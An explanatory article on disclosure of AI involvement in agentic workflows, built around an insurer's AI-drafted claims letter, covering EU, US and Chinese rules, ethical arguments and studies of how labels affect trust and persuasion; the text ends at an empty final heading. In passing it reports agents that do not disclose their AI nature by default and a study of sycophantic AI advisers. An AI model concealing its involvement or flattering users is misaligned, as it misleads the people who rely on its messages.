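# When AI Involvement Must Be Disclosed in Agentic Workflows

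## The steps in an agentic workflow and the people who might be told

Disclosure of AI involvement means telling someone that an artificial intelligence (AI) system wrote, altered or sent what they are reading, or that a machine is answering them. This is fairly simple for a chatbot on a shop's website, where one company runs one system and one customer types to it. It is harder in office work, where one machine may draft a text, a person correct it and another machine send it, and by the time it reaches a reader, nobody in the chain may think of it as AI output. The European Union, several US states and China now require disclosure in some of these cases, though not in the same ones.

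An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and taking actions such as sending messages. The EU's AI Act does not define the term. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call this omission deliberate, since the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. They describe an agent as a system that plans, uses outside tools, works through intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself and adjusts to the results. Disclosure starts to matter to strangers when an agent makes such an outside change, for example by sending an email. An agentic workflow is a chain of steps towards one result in which an agent does at least one step and people or ordinary software may do the rest.

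### A claims letter, step by step

Suppose a pipe bursts in a house and the owner emails the insurer to claim 8,000 euros. The insurer's AI agent reads the email, opens the policy and the claim file, finds a clause that excludes worn flooring, and drafts a letter offering 5,500. A claims handler changes two sentences and approves it. Overnight a mailing system sends the letter under the handler's name. The owner thinks the offer is low and forwards the letter to an adviser.

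| Step | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claimant emails the insurer | A person |
| 2 | The agent reads the email, checks the file and works out a reduced payout | AI |
| 3 | The agent drafts the letter | AI |
| 4 | The handler changes two sentences and approves the letter | A person |
| 5 | The mailing system adds the handler's name and sends the letter | Ordinary software |
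| 6 | The claimant reads the letter and forwards it to an adviser | A person |

The mailing system sends the letter to the claimant as a timed job, with no AI or person involved, and would send a scan of a handwritten letter in the same way. The insurer's log shows an edit and an approval at step 4, but not whether the handler checked the figure of 5,500. The letter contains a decision as well as text, and EU law has a separate duty to tell people when certain high-risk AI systems make or help to make decisions about them.

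Allstate, a large US insurer, already works somewhat like this. *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* (Kell, 2025) reported that all 14,000 of the company's claims investigators used an AI tool, and that AI helped make the 50,000 messages the company sent customers each day more empathetic and free of jargon. In Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025), the chief executive spoke of 15,000 customer service agents who use AI to craft claims emails. InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says*, which retells a Wall Street Journal interview with the chief information officer, puts the number of representatives at 23,000 and says that AI drafts nearly all claims emails and staff check them for accuracy. In that interview, the officer said of the staff that "they're not writing them anymore". Allstate's media team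 then emailed Victor Tangermann, who had covered the story for the news site Futurism, to complain that the Journal's reporting was flawed.

The headcounts matter less than the other discrepancy, which is whether the tool cleans up a person's email or writes the email for a person to check. These are different workflows, and a customer could not tell from the email which one produced it. The arrangement is also likely to change. Kell noted that people at Allstate still made the decisions, but the chief information officer expected the company to let AI hold the conversation eventually, with "the human in the background".

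### How common AI drafting and sending are

Many US workers now draft with AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running survey of US employees, found in August 2026 that 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Writing is their most common use. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reported from Gallup's second-quarter survey that 52% of workers used AI in their role and that 51% of those users wrote or edited with it. Together, these two figures suggest that about a quarter of US workers write or edit with AI at least occasionally. The survey does not count messages, so it cannot show how much of this writing is sent outside the organization.

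Sending is harder to measure and looks much rarer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from the AI company's customers. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, a category Anthropic illustrates with emailing a customer. The data come from one company's traffic, almost half of it software engineering, and were classified by Anthropic's own model, Claude. They also date from late 2025 and early 2026, which is some time ago in this field. A later business survey, PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), suggests a similar pattern. Every wholesale firm surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look things up but not carry anything out.

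So a workflow in which a person reviews the draft before it is sent, like the insurer's, is probably still the usual one for business letters, but software that can do without that person already exists. *Need or Reputation?* (2026), a paper on language models as gatekeepers, notes that email assistants such as Gemini in Gmail and autonomous agents such as OpenClaw already draft and revise sensitive business messages, and that some agents can answer email through a direct connection to the mail system. Gathering information and automatically sending meeting reminders to participants was among the most autonomous activities in Anthropic's data.

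### Who might be told

At the insurer, a claims manager instructs the agent. The manager wrote a standing instruction months earlier, and the claimant's email triggered this letter without anyone requesting it. The manager knows that AI handles claims but may not know what it wrote on Tuesday night. For this reason, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), its non-binding reading of the AI Act's disclosure rules, call for agents to identify themselves even to the people who instruct them, at steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation.

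The internal reviewer, here the handler, has a more practical reason to know where a draft came from. People and language models make different mistakes, and a reviewer who knows the source can look for the right ones. If the agent's drafts arrive in the same queue as those of junior colleagues, the handler may not know which are the agent's.

The direct recipient has the most at stake and sees the least. Here that is the claimant, who receives a letter with a person's name under it. If the insurer doesn't tell the claimant that an agent was involved, the agent's maker probably hasn't made the agent disclose it by default. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that most did not disclose their AI nature to users or third parties by default. They worked from public documents and did not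 test the agents, and the EU's rules had not yet begun to apply. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reports that third parties were clearly affected in 30 of the artifacts in its corpus but rarely got notice or a way to challenge the act. The person who permits an agent's action is often not the person who needs a remedy for it, as with the insurer and the claimant.

Later readers include the adviser and perhaps an ombudsman or a court. They never dealt with the insurer's systems and have only the text, which does not include a notice the claimant saw on a web page before making the claim. The same problem arises in EU law with published content. According to the law firm Covington's (2026) summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, "first exposure" counts separately for each person, so a broadcaster showing AI-made footage has to consider viewers who tune in halfway through. That rule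 does not cover private letters.

Finally, some readers are software, and others read in an official capacity. The adviser's email program may use its own AI to summarise the letter. A regulator examining how the insurer treats its customers may want to know which of 10,000 letters began as an agent's draft, and a disclosure line at the foot of each letter is a poor way to provide that information.

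### Four kinds of disclosure

An interaction notice tells people that they are dealing with an AI system. If the claimant phones the insurer and a voice agent answers, the notice is informative even when the agent only reads out sentences that a person wrote, because the claimant learns that no person is on the line.

A content label is a visible or audible statement that AI made or altered the content. Chinese law calls this an explicit label, and California law calls it a manifest disclosure. Unlike an interaction notice, it concerns the text or picture itself, regardless of who delivers it. In the claims letter example, AI wrote nearly all of the words, but the handler will answer any reply, so the claimant may have no machine to talk to.

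A machine-readable mark is a hidden signal, such as metadata or a watermark, that lets software work out where content came from. China calls it an "implicit label" and California calls it a "latent disclosure". A claimant who simply reads the letter won't see it. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake (an AI-made image, audio or video that passes for real) must label it visibly and cannot rely on the mark that the system's maker embedded.

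A delegation notice identifies whom an agent is acting for. Suppose the insurer's agent writes to a plumber to arrange the repair. The plumber may learn at once that the correspondent is an AI and still not know whether the insurer or the homeowner will pay the bill. In business, knowing who will pay is often more urgent than knowing that the correspondent is an AI.

The claimant could not learn from any of the four whether a person had checked the sum of 5,500. A letter could include all four after a careful review or with no review at all.

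Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, also contains four duties, but only three of them match these four kinds, namely the interaction notice, the machine-readable mark and the content label. The other duty concerns systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits, which the claims letter does not involve. Article 50 has no separate paragraph for the delegation notice, but the European Commission interprets the duty to give an interaction notice as including it.

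### Provider, deployer and principal

EU law assigns these duties by role. A provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The insurer is the provider if it built its agent itself, but if it bought the agent from a software firm that sells it under the firm's own brand, that firm is the provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another firm's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new system, while the original firm remains responsible for the original. The agent usually runs on a language model from yet another company. Nannini and colleagues stress that the model's provider and the agent's provider may be separate legal entities with separate obligations, and Article 50 applies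 to the agent's provider.

A deployer is the person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. Having authority means taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, even without control of the technology. The insurer is the deployer here, and the claimant is not, even if a chatbot wrote the first email, because the definition excludes private use.

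The European Commission does not treat employees who act under a company's instructions and control as separate deployers, so the handler would not be one, even though the handler approved the letter and it went out under the handler's name. The same goes for contractors and freelancers who help to operate the system on the company's behalf and under its responsibility, so the insurer would remain the deployer if it moved its claims desk to an outside firm on those terms. A company that orders an advertisement from an agency, and takes no part in deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, an insurer that hires an independent loss adjuster would probably not be the deployer of an AI system that the adjuster chose to use for the report, although much would depend on the contract's terms on control. A mailing firm that only transmits the letter is not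 a deployer either, but the Commission strongly encourages such firms to leave marks and labels in place.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from the law of agency. In the claims letter, the insurer is both the principal and the deployer, but different parties can hold these roles. If a travel company runs an agent that books a hotel for a customer, the company is the deployer and the customer, whose name the hotel wants, is the principal.

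One workflow can therefore put duties on several parties. The software firm must build the agent so that people learn they are dealing with AI, and must ensure that the agent's output carries a machine-readable mark. The insurer must label deepfakes and certain texts it publishes on matters of public interest. The European Commission says explicitly that more than one of these duties can apply to a single system. Whether the claims letter triggers any of these duties depends on what counts as direct interaction and on how much the handler changes when reviewing it.

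The three legal systems impose duties at different points in the chain. EU law places duties on the provider at the design stage and on the deployer when content is published. Several US states regulate the interaction itself, and often require disclosure only if a person might be misled or asks outright whether a machine is answering. California also requires the makers of large generative systems to build disclosures into images, video and audio. China regulates the content, with duties for the service that generates it, the platform that carries it and the user who posts it.

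## Arguments for and against a duty to disclose AI involvement

When a duty to disclose should begin depends on what the disclosure is for. The European Commission gives Article 50 several purposes, including reducing deception and fraud, helping people make informed decisions, and protecting trust in the information that a society shares. A disclosure can serve one of these purposes without serving another. For example, a claimant who learns that an agent drafted the insurer's letter is no longer mistaken about who wrote it, but still cannot tell whether 5,500 euros is the right sum or who could change it. The arguments for disclosure rest on four grounds: deception, reliance, accountability and shared information. The steps at which the duty should start and end differ for each ground.

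### What people say they want to know

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,000 US adults, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people made a picture, video or text, and 12% felt confident that they could. Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection* reported this as a wish for labels, although wanting to be able to tell is not quite the same as wanting labels. The polling firm Verasight did ask about labels, and its *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* reports that 71% of US adults favoured requiring them and 6% were opposed.

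More people want disclosure when more is at stake. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reported that 81% of US adults thought a healthcare provider should tell them if AI helped to make a diagnosis, 72% if it took notes during an appointment and 56% if it scheduled one. The last figure is surprising because a wrong appointment time does little harm and is easy to spot, so something other than fear of error must explain part of the demand.

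People also want some other disclosures more, such as how companies use their data. The Advertising Club's *AI Transparency Won't Build Trust Unless It Solves the Right Problem* describes an advertising industry study in which 85% of US consumers said companies should have to disclose AI use. Asked what they most wanted companies to disclose, 72% chose how their data is used and 51% chose whether advertising involved AI.

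People are less likely to consider disclosure necessary when they imagine themselves as the sender. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave each of 727 US participants one short scenario about AI-assisted writing, such as a cover letter or a tutorial, and asked whether disclosure was necessary. Participants who took the writer's role had about 80% lower odds of saying yes than those who took the reader's. The gap was widest where the writer let the AI lead, and the study estimated almost no gap where the writer steered it closely. The insurer's standing instruction leaves nearly everything to the agent, so a rule that let the insurer judge when to disclose would probably disappoint claimants. Still, people can want information they have no right to, and survey respondents give up nothing by asking for more of it.

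### Deception

People who receive a letter with a name under it assume that a person wrote it, and that assumption affects what they do next. If an AI wrote the letter, the sender knows the assumption is false and could correct it in one line. A sender who stays silent therefore benefits from a false belief and owes the recipient a correction.

The assumption seems normal. *Who are you?* (2026), a study in which judges tried to detect an AI imitating particular people, notes that in everyday exchanges people believe their correspondent is who they claim to be. The importance of the assumption depends on the message. A claimant who thinks a handler considered the case may accept the offer as a careful judgement, or write back and appeal to the handler's sympathy. A patient who gets an appointment reminder will arrive at the same time whether a person or an AI wrote it.

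In *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, the philosophers Sahebi and Montefiore (2026) describe a case where a speech's value depends almost entirely on who wrote it. At a woman's funeral, a friend of many years delivers a eulogy, and the woman's child later discovers that AI wrote it. The friend's good wishes may be sincere, but the speech is not the evidence of them that the mourners took it to be. Sahebi and Montefiore argue that when people present AI text as their own, they signal both that they agree with it and that they wrote it. They accept that not disclosing can still be permissible, for instance if the friend was too grief-stricken to write.

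Traditional definitions of deception require an intention to mislead, and the insurer's staff may not have had one. In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025), ethicist Judith Simon drops that requirement because a false belief can do the same harm without it and because outsiders often cannot establish what anyone intended. She concedes that this blurs the line between deception and a mistake. Tarsney's test in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) doesn't depend on intent either. An AI statement is deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. For the letter, the test is whether the claimant would see the offer differently after learning how the insurer produced it.

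A milder duty would be to answer truthfully when asked. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that a conversational AI should always identify itself when asked a direct question, such as whether it is human. This helps people who already suspect AI is involved. But *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* points out that a patient with a strong aversion to AI may not ask, because it has not occurred to them that AI might be involved.

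On the deception argument, the duty to disclose lasts from the moment the recipient would otherwise form the false belief that a human wrote the letter until the recipient knows that AI was involved. For the claimant, it begins on opening the letter. The handler's name at the bottom does not end the duty and may make the deception worse, since the name suggests a human writer.

### Reliance

Recipients can rarely check a message's content, so they rely on signs of care such as fluent prose, correct terminology and a familiar format. In *AI Workslop*, de Fine Licht (2026) observes that generative models make all of these almost effortless to produce, whether or not the content is any good. De Fine Licht cites a survey of US desk workers in which 37.6% had received workslop, AI-made work that looks adequate but lacks substance, in the past month. They estimated that it took up about 3.3 hours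 a month, most of it spent reading, evaluating and reworking. If these signs no longer reliably indicate care, recipients need to know the source of a text to decide how far to trust it.

The last step of this argument is weak. "Made with AI" covers both a careful summary by a strong model and a careless one by a weak model, so a recipient who knows only that AI was used learns little about reliability. Tarsney would go much further than this label and have AI content carry the name of the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* asks clinicians to explain what function a language model performed, how far a person reviewed its work and what remains uncertain. A claimant would learn more from a sentence saying that a handler had checked the figure against the policy than from any label about AI.

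Reliance begins earlier in the workflow than deception. The handler relies on the agent's draft at step 4, before the claimant has seen anything, and can check the exclusion clause if told that AI drafted the text. The duty to disclose ends when the person relying on the text can verify it, or when someone competent has verified it and says so. Reliance is a strong reason to tell the handler, but a rather weak reason to put a single line at the foot of the claimant's letter.

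### Accountability

When an insurer reduces someone's payout, that person needs to know who is responsible for the decision and how to contest it. Software cannot be held responsible, so a person or company must be, and the recipient must be able to find them. In *Authorship and ChatGPT*, van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue that ChatGPT is not an author because it cannot assert or promise and has no beliefs or intentions. According to Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, Douglas Portmore, editor-in-chief of the journal *Ethics*, also holds that AI tools cannot be authors, because authors must be able to take moral and legal responsibility for a submission.

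These premises support naming somebody, but not obviously mentioning AI. If the letter gives the handler's name and telephone number, and the handler can reopen the claim, the accountability argument may not justify any further disclosure, even though the claimant still believes that the handler wrote the letter.

The AI becomes relevant again if the named person has little real control. De Fine Licht describes experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people were much more willing to let a machine cheat for them when they could give it a vague goal instead of an explicit instruction. A handler who approves drafts may likewise feel less responsible for a figure that someone else's standing instruction produced, though the parallel is loose because the handler is not cheating. A claimant contesting that figure would also argue differently against a software error than against a handler's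 judgement.

Hatherley (2024) suggests in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that a disclosure mandate could help those involved avoid accountability for harm. For example, an insurer could add a footer warning that AI makes mistakes, leaving the claimant to find them. On this argument, the duty to disclose begins when a message has consequences for its recipient and ends once someone who can change the outcome takes responsibility for it.

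### Shared information

The last argument is that an unlabeled AI letter can contribute to harming people who may never see it. Readers cannot reliably tell AI text from human text, so if enough AI text circulates without a label, they have to suspect all of it, including what people wrote themselves. Each sender does little of the damage and so has little reason to stop, which is the usual case for a general rule.

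According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), reviewers of applications and other submissions who cannot verify a disclosure must assume that any text may come from AI, which makes review more burdensome even for texts that do not. Simon expects a similar loss of trust to reach honest sources in politics, science and the media. The philosopher Daniel Dennett put the point most strongly in 2023. He called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and, according to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, demanded "horrific penalties" for disabling watermarks. John Danaher examined this argument on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions and did not think it particularly good. Much of the case is a prediction about society as a whole, which is hard to test on any one message.

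On this argument, the duty begins when a text leaves the sender, whether or not it misleads anyone in particular. The duty remains after a careful review, because a stranger still cannot tell which texts came from machines. It also still applies when the letter is passed to the adviser and to anyone after that. The argument is much stronger for published articles and reviews than for a private letter about a burst pipe.

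### Secretaries, ghostwriters and spellcheckers

Senders have always had help. A manager who signs a letter that a secretary composed deceives nobody, because people in business know that secretaries draft letters. Using AI is comparable when recipients know that such help is common and the sender decided what the message should say. Fang and colleagues found some support for this comparison, since readers thought disclosure less necessary when the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it. The comparison applies better to the wording of the insurer's letter than to the sum offered. Few claimants would mind if a secretary had phrased the offer, but most would be surprised to hear that the secretary had calculated the sum.

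Ghostwriters go further and may write a whole book under someone else's name. Anderson's *If using ChatGPT is cheating, what about ghostwriting?* traces the word to a 1908 Nebraska newspaper and finds unease about the practice ever since. In the mid-twentieth century, scholars could still use "ghostwriting" and "forgery" interchangeably. A similar but more respectable practice in science is for a senior author to direct a paper without drafting it. *Authorship without writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares this to using language models, and argues that journals should either recognise some comparable uses as legitimate or fundamentally revise their criteria for authorship.

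One reply is that a human ghostwriter can take the blame. Anderson notes that Kristi Noem, the former US homeland security secretary, blamed one for her memoir's false claim about meeting Kim Jong Un. According to *The Ethics of AI-Assisted Creative Work*, an AI has no reputation to lose, and it works faster and more cheaply than any ghostwriter could. These differences matter for accountability and for the volume of text in circulation, but they don't affect the deception argument, because a memoir's reader is just as wrong about who wrote it whether the ghostwriter is a human or an AI. Anyone who relies on that argument should probably want more openness about human ghostwriters as well.

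Nobody expects a notice about a spellchecker. Sahebi and Montefiore explain that this is because good spelling seldom matters to the reader, though it would at a spelling bee. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* applies a similar idea to hospitals. Grammar editing of text that a clinician has approved may need no individual notice, but a risk estimate for a particular patient does. In an online debate, *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, one participant accepted that a notice about using a dictionary would be ridiculous, but compared AI to a calculator that makes random errors. Readers of 80 pages of sums would want to know that the author had used such a calculator, even if the author promised to have checked the sums.

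### If everyone comes to expect AI

If recipients come to take AI drafting for granted, they will have no false belief to correct, and the deception argument will no longer apply. Sahebi and Montefiore accept that what counts as trivial changes with social norms. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers may already see AI as part of their surroundings.

Many recipients do not yet expect AI involvement, at least in medicine. Yam and colleagues found that 16% of US adults thought their healthcare providers had ever used AI in their care, 37% thought not and 46% were unsure. People who suspect that AI is widely used still do not know whether it was used for a particular letter. Someone who thinks any message might come from a machine is no longer deceived but doubts every message, which is the harm the shared-information argument predicts. Expectations also change faster in some settings than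 in others. Daily Tribune's *Transparency always wins* (2026) reported an international survey in which 53% accepted AI-generated content in entertainment but only 21% in news. The deception argument will probably weaken first for routine business mail and last for condolences.

### If only accuracy matters

If the policy does exclude the flooring and 5,500 euros is the correct amount, it is hard to say what the claimant lost by not knowing about the agent. Hatherley's paper defends a similar position for medicine, rejecting arguments for disclosure based on risk, patients' rights, materiality and autonomy. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* also doubts that autonomy gives patients a clear claim over the tools a clinician reasons with. However, Hatherley has also argued for disclosure, in *Data over dialogue* (2025), partly on the ground that patients need the information to give informed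 consent.

The claimant, however, does not know that the sum is correct, and how the insurer arrived at it is part of the evidence. In other messages, accuracy matters little. After a fatal shooting at Michigan State University in 2023, Vanderbilt University sent its students an email about taking care of each other, with a note in tiny type that it paraphrased ChatGPT. Anderson recounts that students were outraged, though none of those quoted disputed the email's content. The objection does seem right for appointment times and delivery dates, since a correct message serves its purpose whoever wrote it.

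### The cost to honest senders and the problem of too many notices

Vanderbilt disclosed its use of AI in an email and had to apologise. If it had left out the disclosure, the email would probably have passed without comment. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which disclosing AI use lowered trust in the sender, and *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) warns that labels may cast doubt on accurate text while unlabelled falsehoods benefit. Writers seem aware of the risk, as *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) reports that they are far less likely to disclose help from AI than from a person.

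Some of this penalty is fair. If students value the effort behind a message of sympathy, they can reasonably think less of one that took none. The penalty is unfair when a sound letter loses credit for disclosing AI use and a competitor's undisclosed one does not. Requiring everyone to disclose would remove the competitor's advantage, but only if someone can enforce the rule, and *Flow-by-Flow* argues that nobody can for text. It cites a test in which detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English writers. Enforcement is less of a problem when software discloses AI use by default, or when an auditor can check disclosures against a company's logs, than when disclosure depends on each writer's honesty.

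Notices can also become so common that people stop reading them. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* would therefore limit disclosure to material uses, informing patients when AI meaningfully influences a diagnosis or treatment but not about every background algorithm. But the sender then decides what is material, and *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* notes that a clinician may not know what a particular patient cares about. Tarsney suggests a code that readers can scan for details, which would help a little by keeping the notice short for those who do not care.

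### Compelled speech in the United States

American law raises a free-speech objection to mandatory disclosure that has no close counterpart in the EU debate. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court wrote that the First Amendment protects "the right to refrain from speaking". Morgan (2025) cites the case in *It's Time for the Supreme Court to Fix the Zauderer Problem* to criticize how courts now treat compelled disclosure. FIRE, a free-speech group, applies the objection to AI in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*. It argues that speech made with AI has the same protection as any other speech, and that states should first enforce their existing laws on fraud and defamation.

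How strong the objection is depends on which test a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and few laws pass.
- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
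- The *Zauderer* test applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They need only relate reasonably to a substantial interest without being unduly burdensome, and most pass.

CDT (2025), a digital-rights group, adds a still easier test for disclosures about conduct that the state already regulates.

Courts have been narrowing the *Zauderer* category. They have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk. In March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to block a California law that makes AI developers summarise their training data. But the judge applied *Central Hudson* and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Political speech has stronger protection. FIRE reports that a federal court in *Kohls v. Bonta* struck down California's law on election deepfakes, including its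 disclosure requirements.

A disclosure duty may also threaten anonymity. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reports criticism that enforcing a law against undisclosed bots may expose the person behind an account, but says the EU partly avoids this by placing the duty on the provider.

A line saying that an AI system drafted a claims letter is factual and takes no side, so an insurer would struggle to call it controversial. Requiring the same line on a political leaflet would probably trigger strict scrutiny. Some judges and companies would limit *Zauderer* to laws that prevent commercial deception, but a duty to correct a customer's false belief could survive even under that reading. A duty meant to protect the health of public information, covering every text whether it misleads or not, would be much harder to defend. US legislators therefore have a legal reason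 to write narrow disclosure rules for cases where customers would be misled, even if they find the broader argument convincing.

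## What disclosure does to trust, persuasion and behaviour

Supporters of disclosure expect recipients to act differently once they know AI was involved, and critics expect senders who are honest about using it to lose trust. Experimenters usually test this by giving everyone the same message, telling a randomly chosen group that AI wrote it, and comparing the responses. Disclosure fairly consistently makes people think less of the sender and slightly less of the content. It seldom makes a message less persuasive, and its effect on purchases and other behaviour ranges from none to very large.

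Many of these studies report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small, and the two groups' answers still mostly overlap.

### Trust in the sender

The broadest evidence comes from Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025), a set of 13 experiments on tasks from writing to data analysis and art. Over 5,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, and they had less trust in people who disclosed using AI. In one experiment, which Glessmer (2025) describes in reading notes on the paper, students had less trust in a teacher who had graded a test with AI than in one who had used a teaching assistant or mentioned no help. Trust still fell when disclosure was mandatory and when participants knew about the AI beforehand.

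Participants also had less trust in a person who disclosed AI use than in an AI agent that did the same task alone. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to ambiguity about the person's role. If this applies to claims letters, a handler who discloses using an agent could earn less trust than an agent writing in its own name, even though the handler adds a check.

Schilke and Reimann, writing for the University of Arizona, report that trust falls further when AI use is discovered later than when the user discloses it. A sender who cares only about trust therefore has to weigh a certain loss from disclosing against a larger but uncertain loss from staying silent. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure, for example, staying silent would preserve more trust on average as long as the chance of exposure was below one half. That chance is probably much lower for a routine private email,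 so the finding is a weaker reason to disclose than it first seems.

Studies of managers' emails find that AI can improve a message but make its sender seem less sincere. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that Cardon and Coman surveyed 1,100 professionals about congratulatory emails written with varying amounts of AI help. Participants often called the AI-assisted emails professional, but ScienceBlog reports that only 40% to 52% thought a supervisor who relied heavily on AI was sincere. PsyPost notes that participants judged their own AI use more kindly than their supervisor's, much like the writers in Fang and colleagues' study. In a related study, which the Warrington College of Business describes, professionals read a correction, a congratulation and an apology by ChatGPT and by Google's Help Me Write. Those who did not know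 the source viewed every message positively, but those who knew found all the ChatGPT messages and one of Google's less sincere and caring.

Disclosing AI involvement seems to harm readers' impressions of a writer most in personal messages. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analysed 990 evaluations of writers before and after readers learned that AI was involved. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell, most steeply for social and interpersonal writing.

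Patients reacted more mildly in the study that most resembles the insurer's workflow. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a US health system's patient committee in late 2023. Each member read replies to imagined questions about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. A physician or GPT-3.5 had written each reply. Independently of who wrote it, the researchers added a statement naming AI or the clinician as the author, or added none, so the statement was sometimes false.

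Patients preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale, and by 0.43 points on how cared for they felt. A statement that AI had written the reply lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no statement, and by 0.13 compared with a statement naming the clinician. With the AI statement, 78% of patients were satisfied, compared with 81% with no statement. On these figures, a clinic that switched to AI drafts and disclosed it would still increase patient satisfaction. The seriousness of the question made no detectable difference to how much disclosure lowered satisfaction, which is surprising because patients want disclosure much more for a diagnosis than for scheduling.

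### Belief in the content

In early work on labelled news, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate and less worth sharing, whether or not they were true. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to readers' assumption that AI had made up the whole story.

Later studies mostly found a modest effect in the same direction. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* tested 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited through random postal addresses, a better sample than the usual paid volunteers. They read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the article ended with an icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of its range.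 It also reduced interest in the policy but did not make participants more worried about online misinformation in general.

Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI-generated images. Every label they tested reduced belief in the post's claim, and the plain "AI-generated" label reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which a label did not change trust in a text's quality, but people saw creators who had used AI as less qualified and less hard-working. For AI videos, *From AI labels to trust* found that a label made the footage seem less authentic without directly changing trust, perceived risk or willingness to share it. A label about origin should do roughly this, since an AI-made video can still convey correct information.

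### Persuasion

People can think a message is less accurate and still change their minds because of it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about who wrote it. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

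The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label might have removed up to about a fifth of the persuasive effect, but a much larger reduction would not fit the data. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% accepted that AI was the author, so the small change was not simply due to disbelief. Older participants were an exception, as their support rose about three points less when the label named AI than when it named a human.

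The study's findings may not apply to ordinary business messages, because participants started with weak opinions, the texts relied on evidence, and the words "expert AI model" may have offset any distrust of machines. But in the British study, a label that simply named ChatGPT also didn't significantly change support for basic income, though it made the article seem less accurate.

Studies that do find a persuasion penalty often measure how persuasive people think an argument is, rather than its effect on their views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which participants rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. Gallegos and colleagues point out that such ratings do not reliably predict whether people change their minds.

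Stronger warnings also do little to protect people from persuasive AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) gave 2,610 people advice from a sycophantic AI, one that tends to agree with its users. A basic notice that the adviser was AI had no significant effect on any perception of it, possibly because chatbot users already know what it is. A label warning of sycophancy lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far people followed the advice.

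### Buying, clicking and paying

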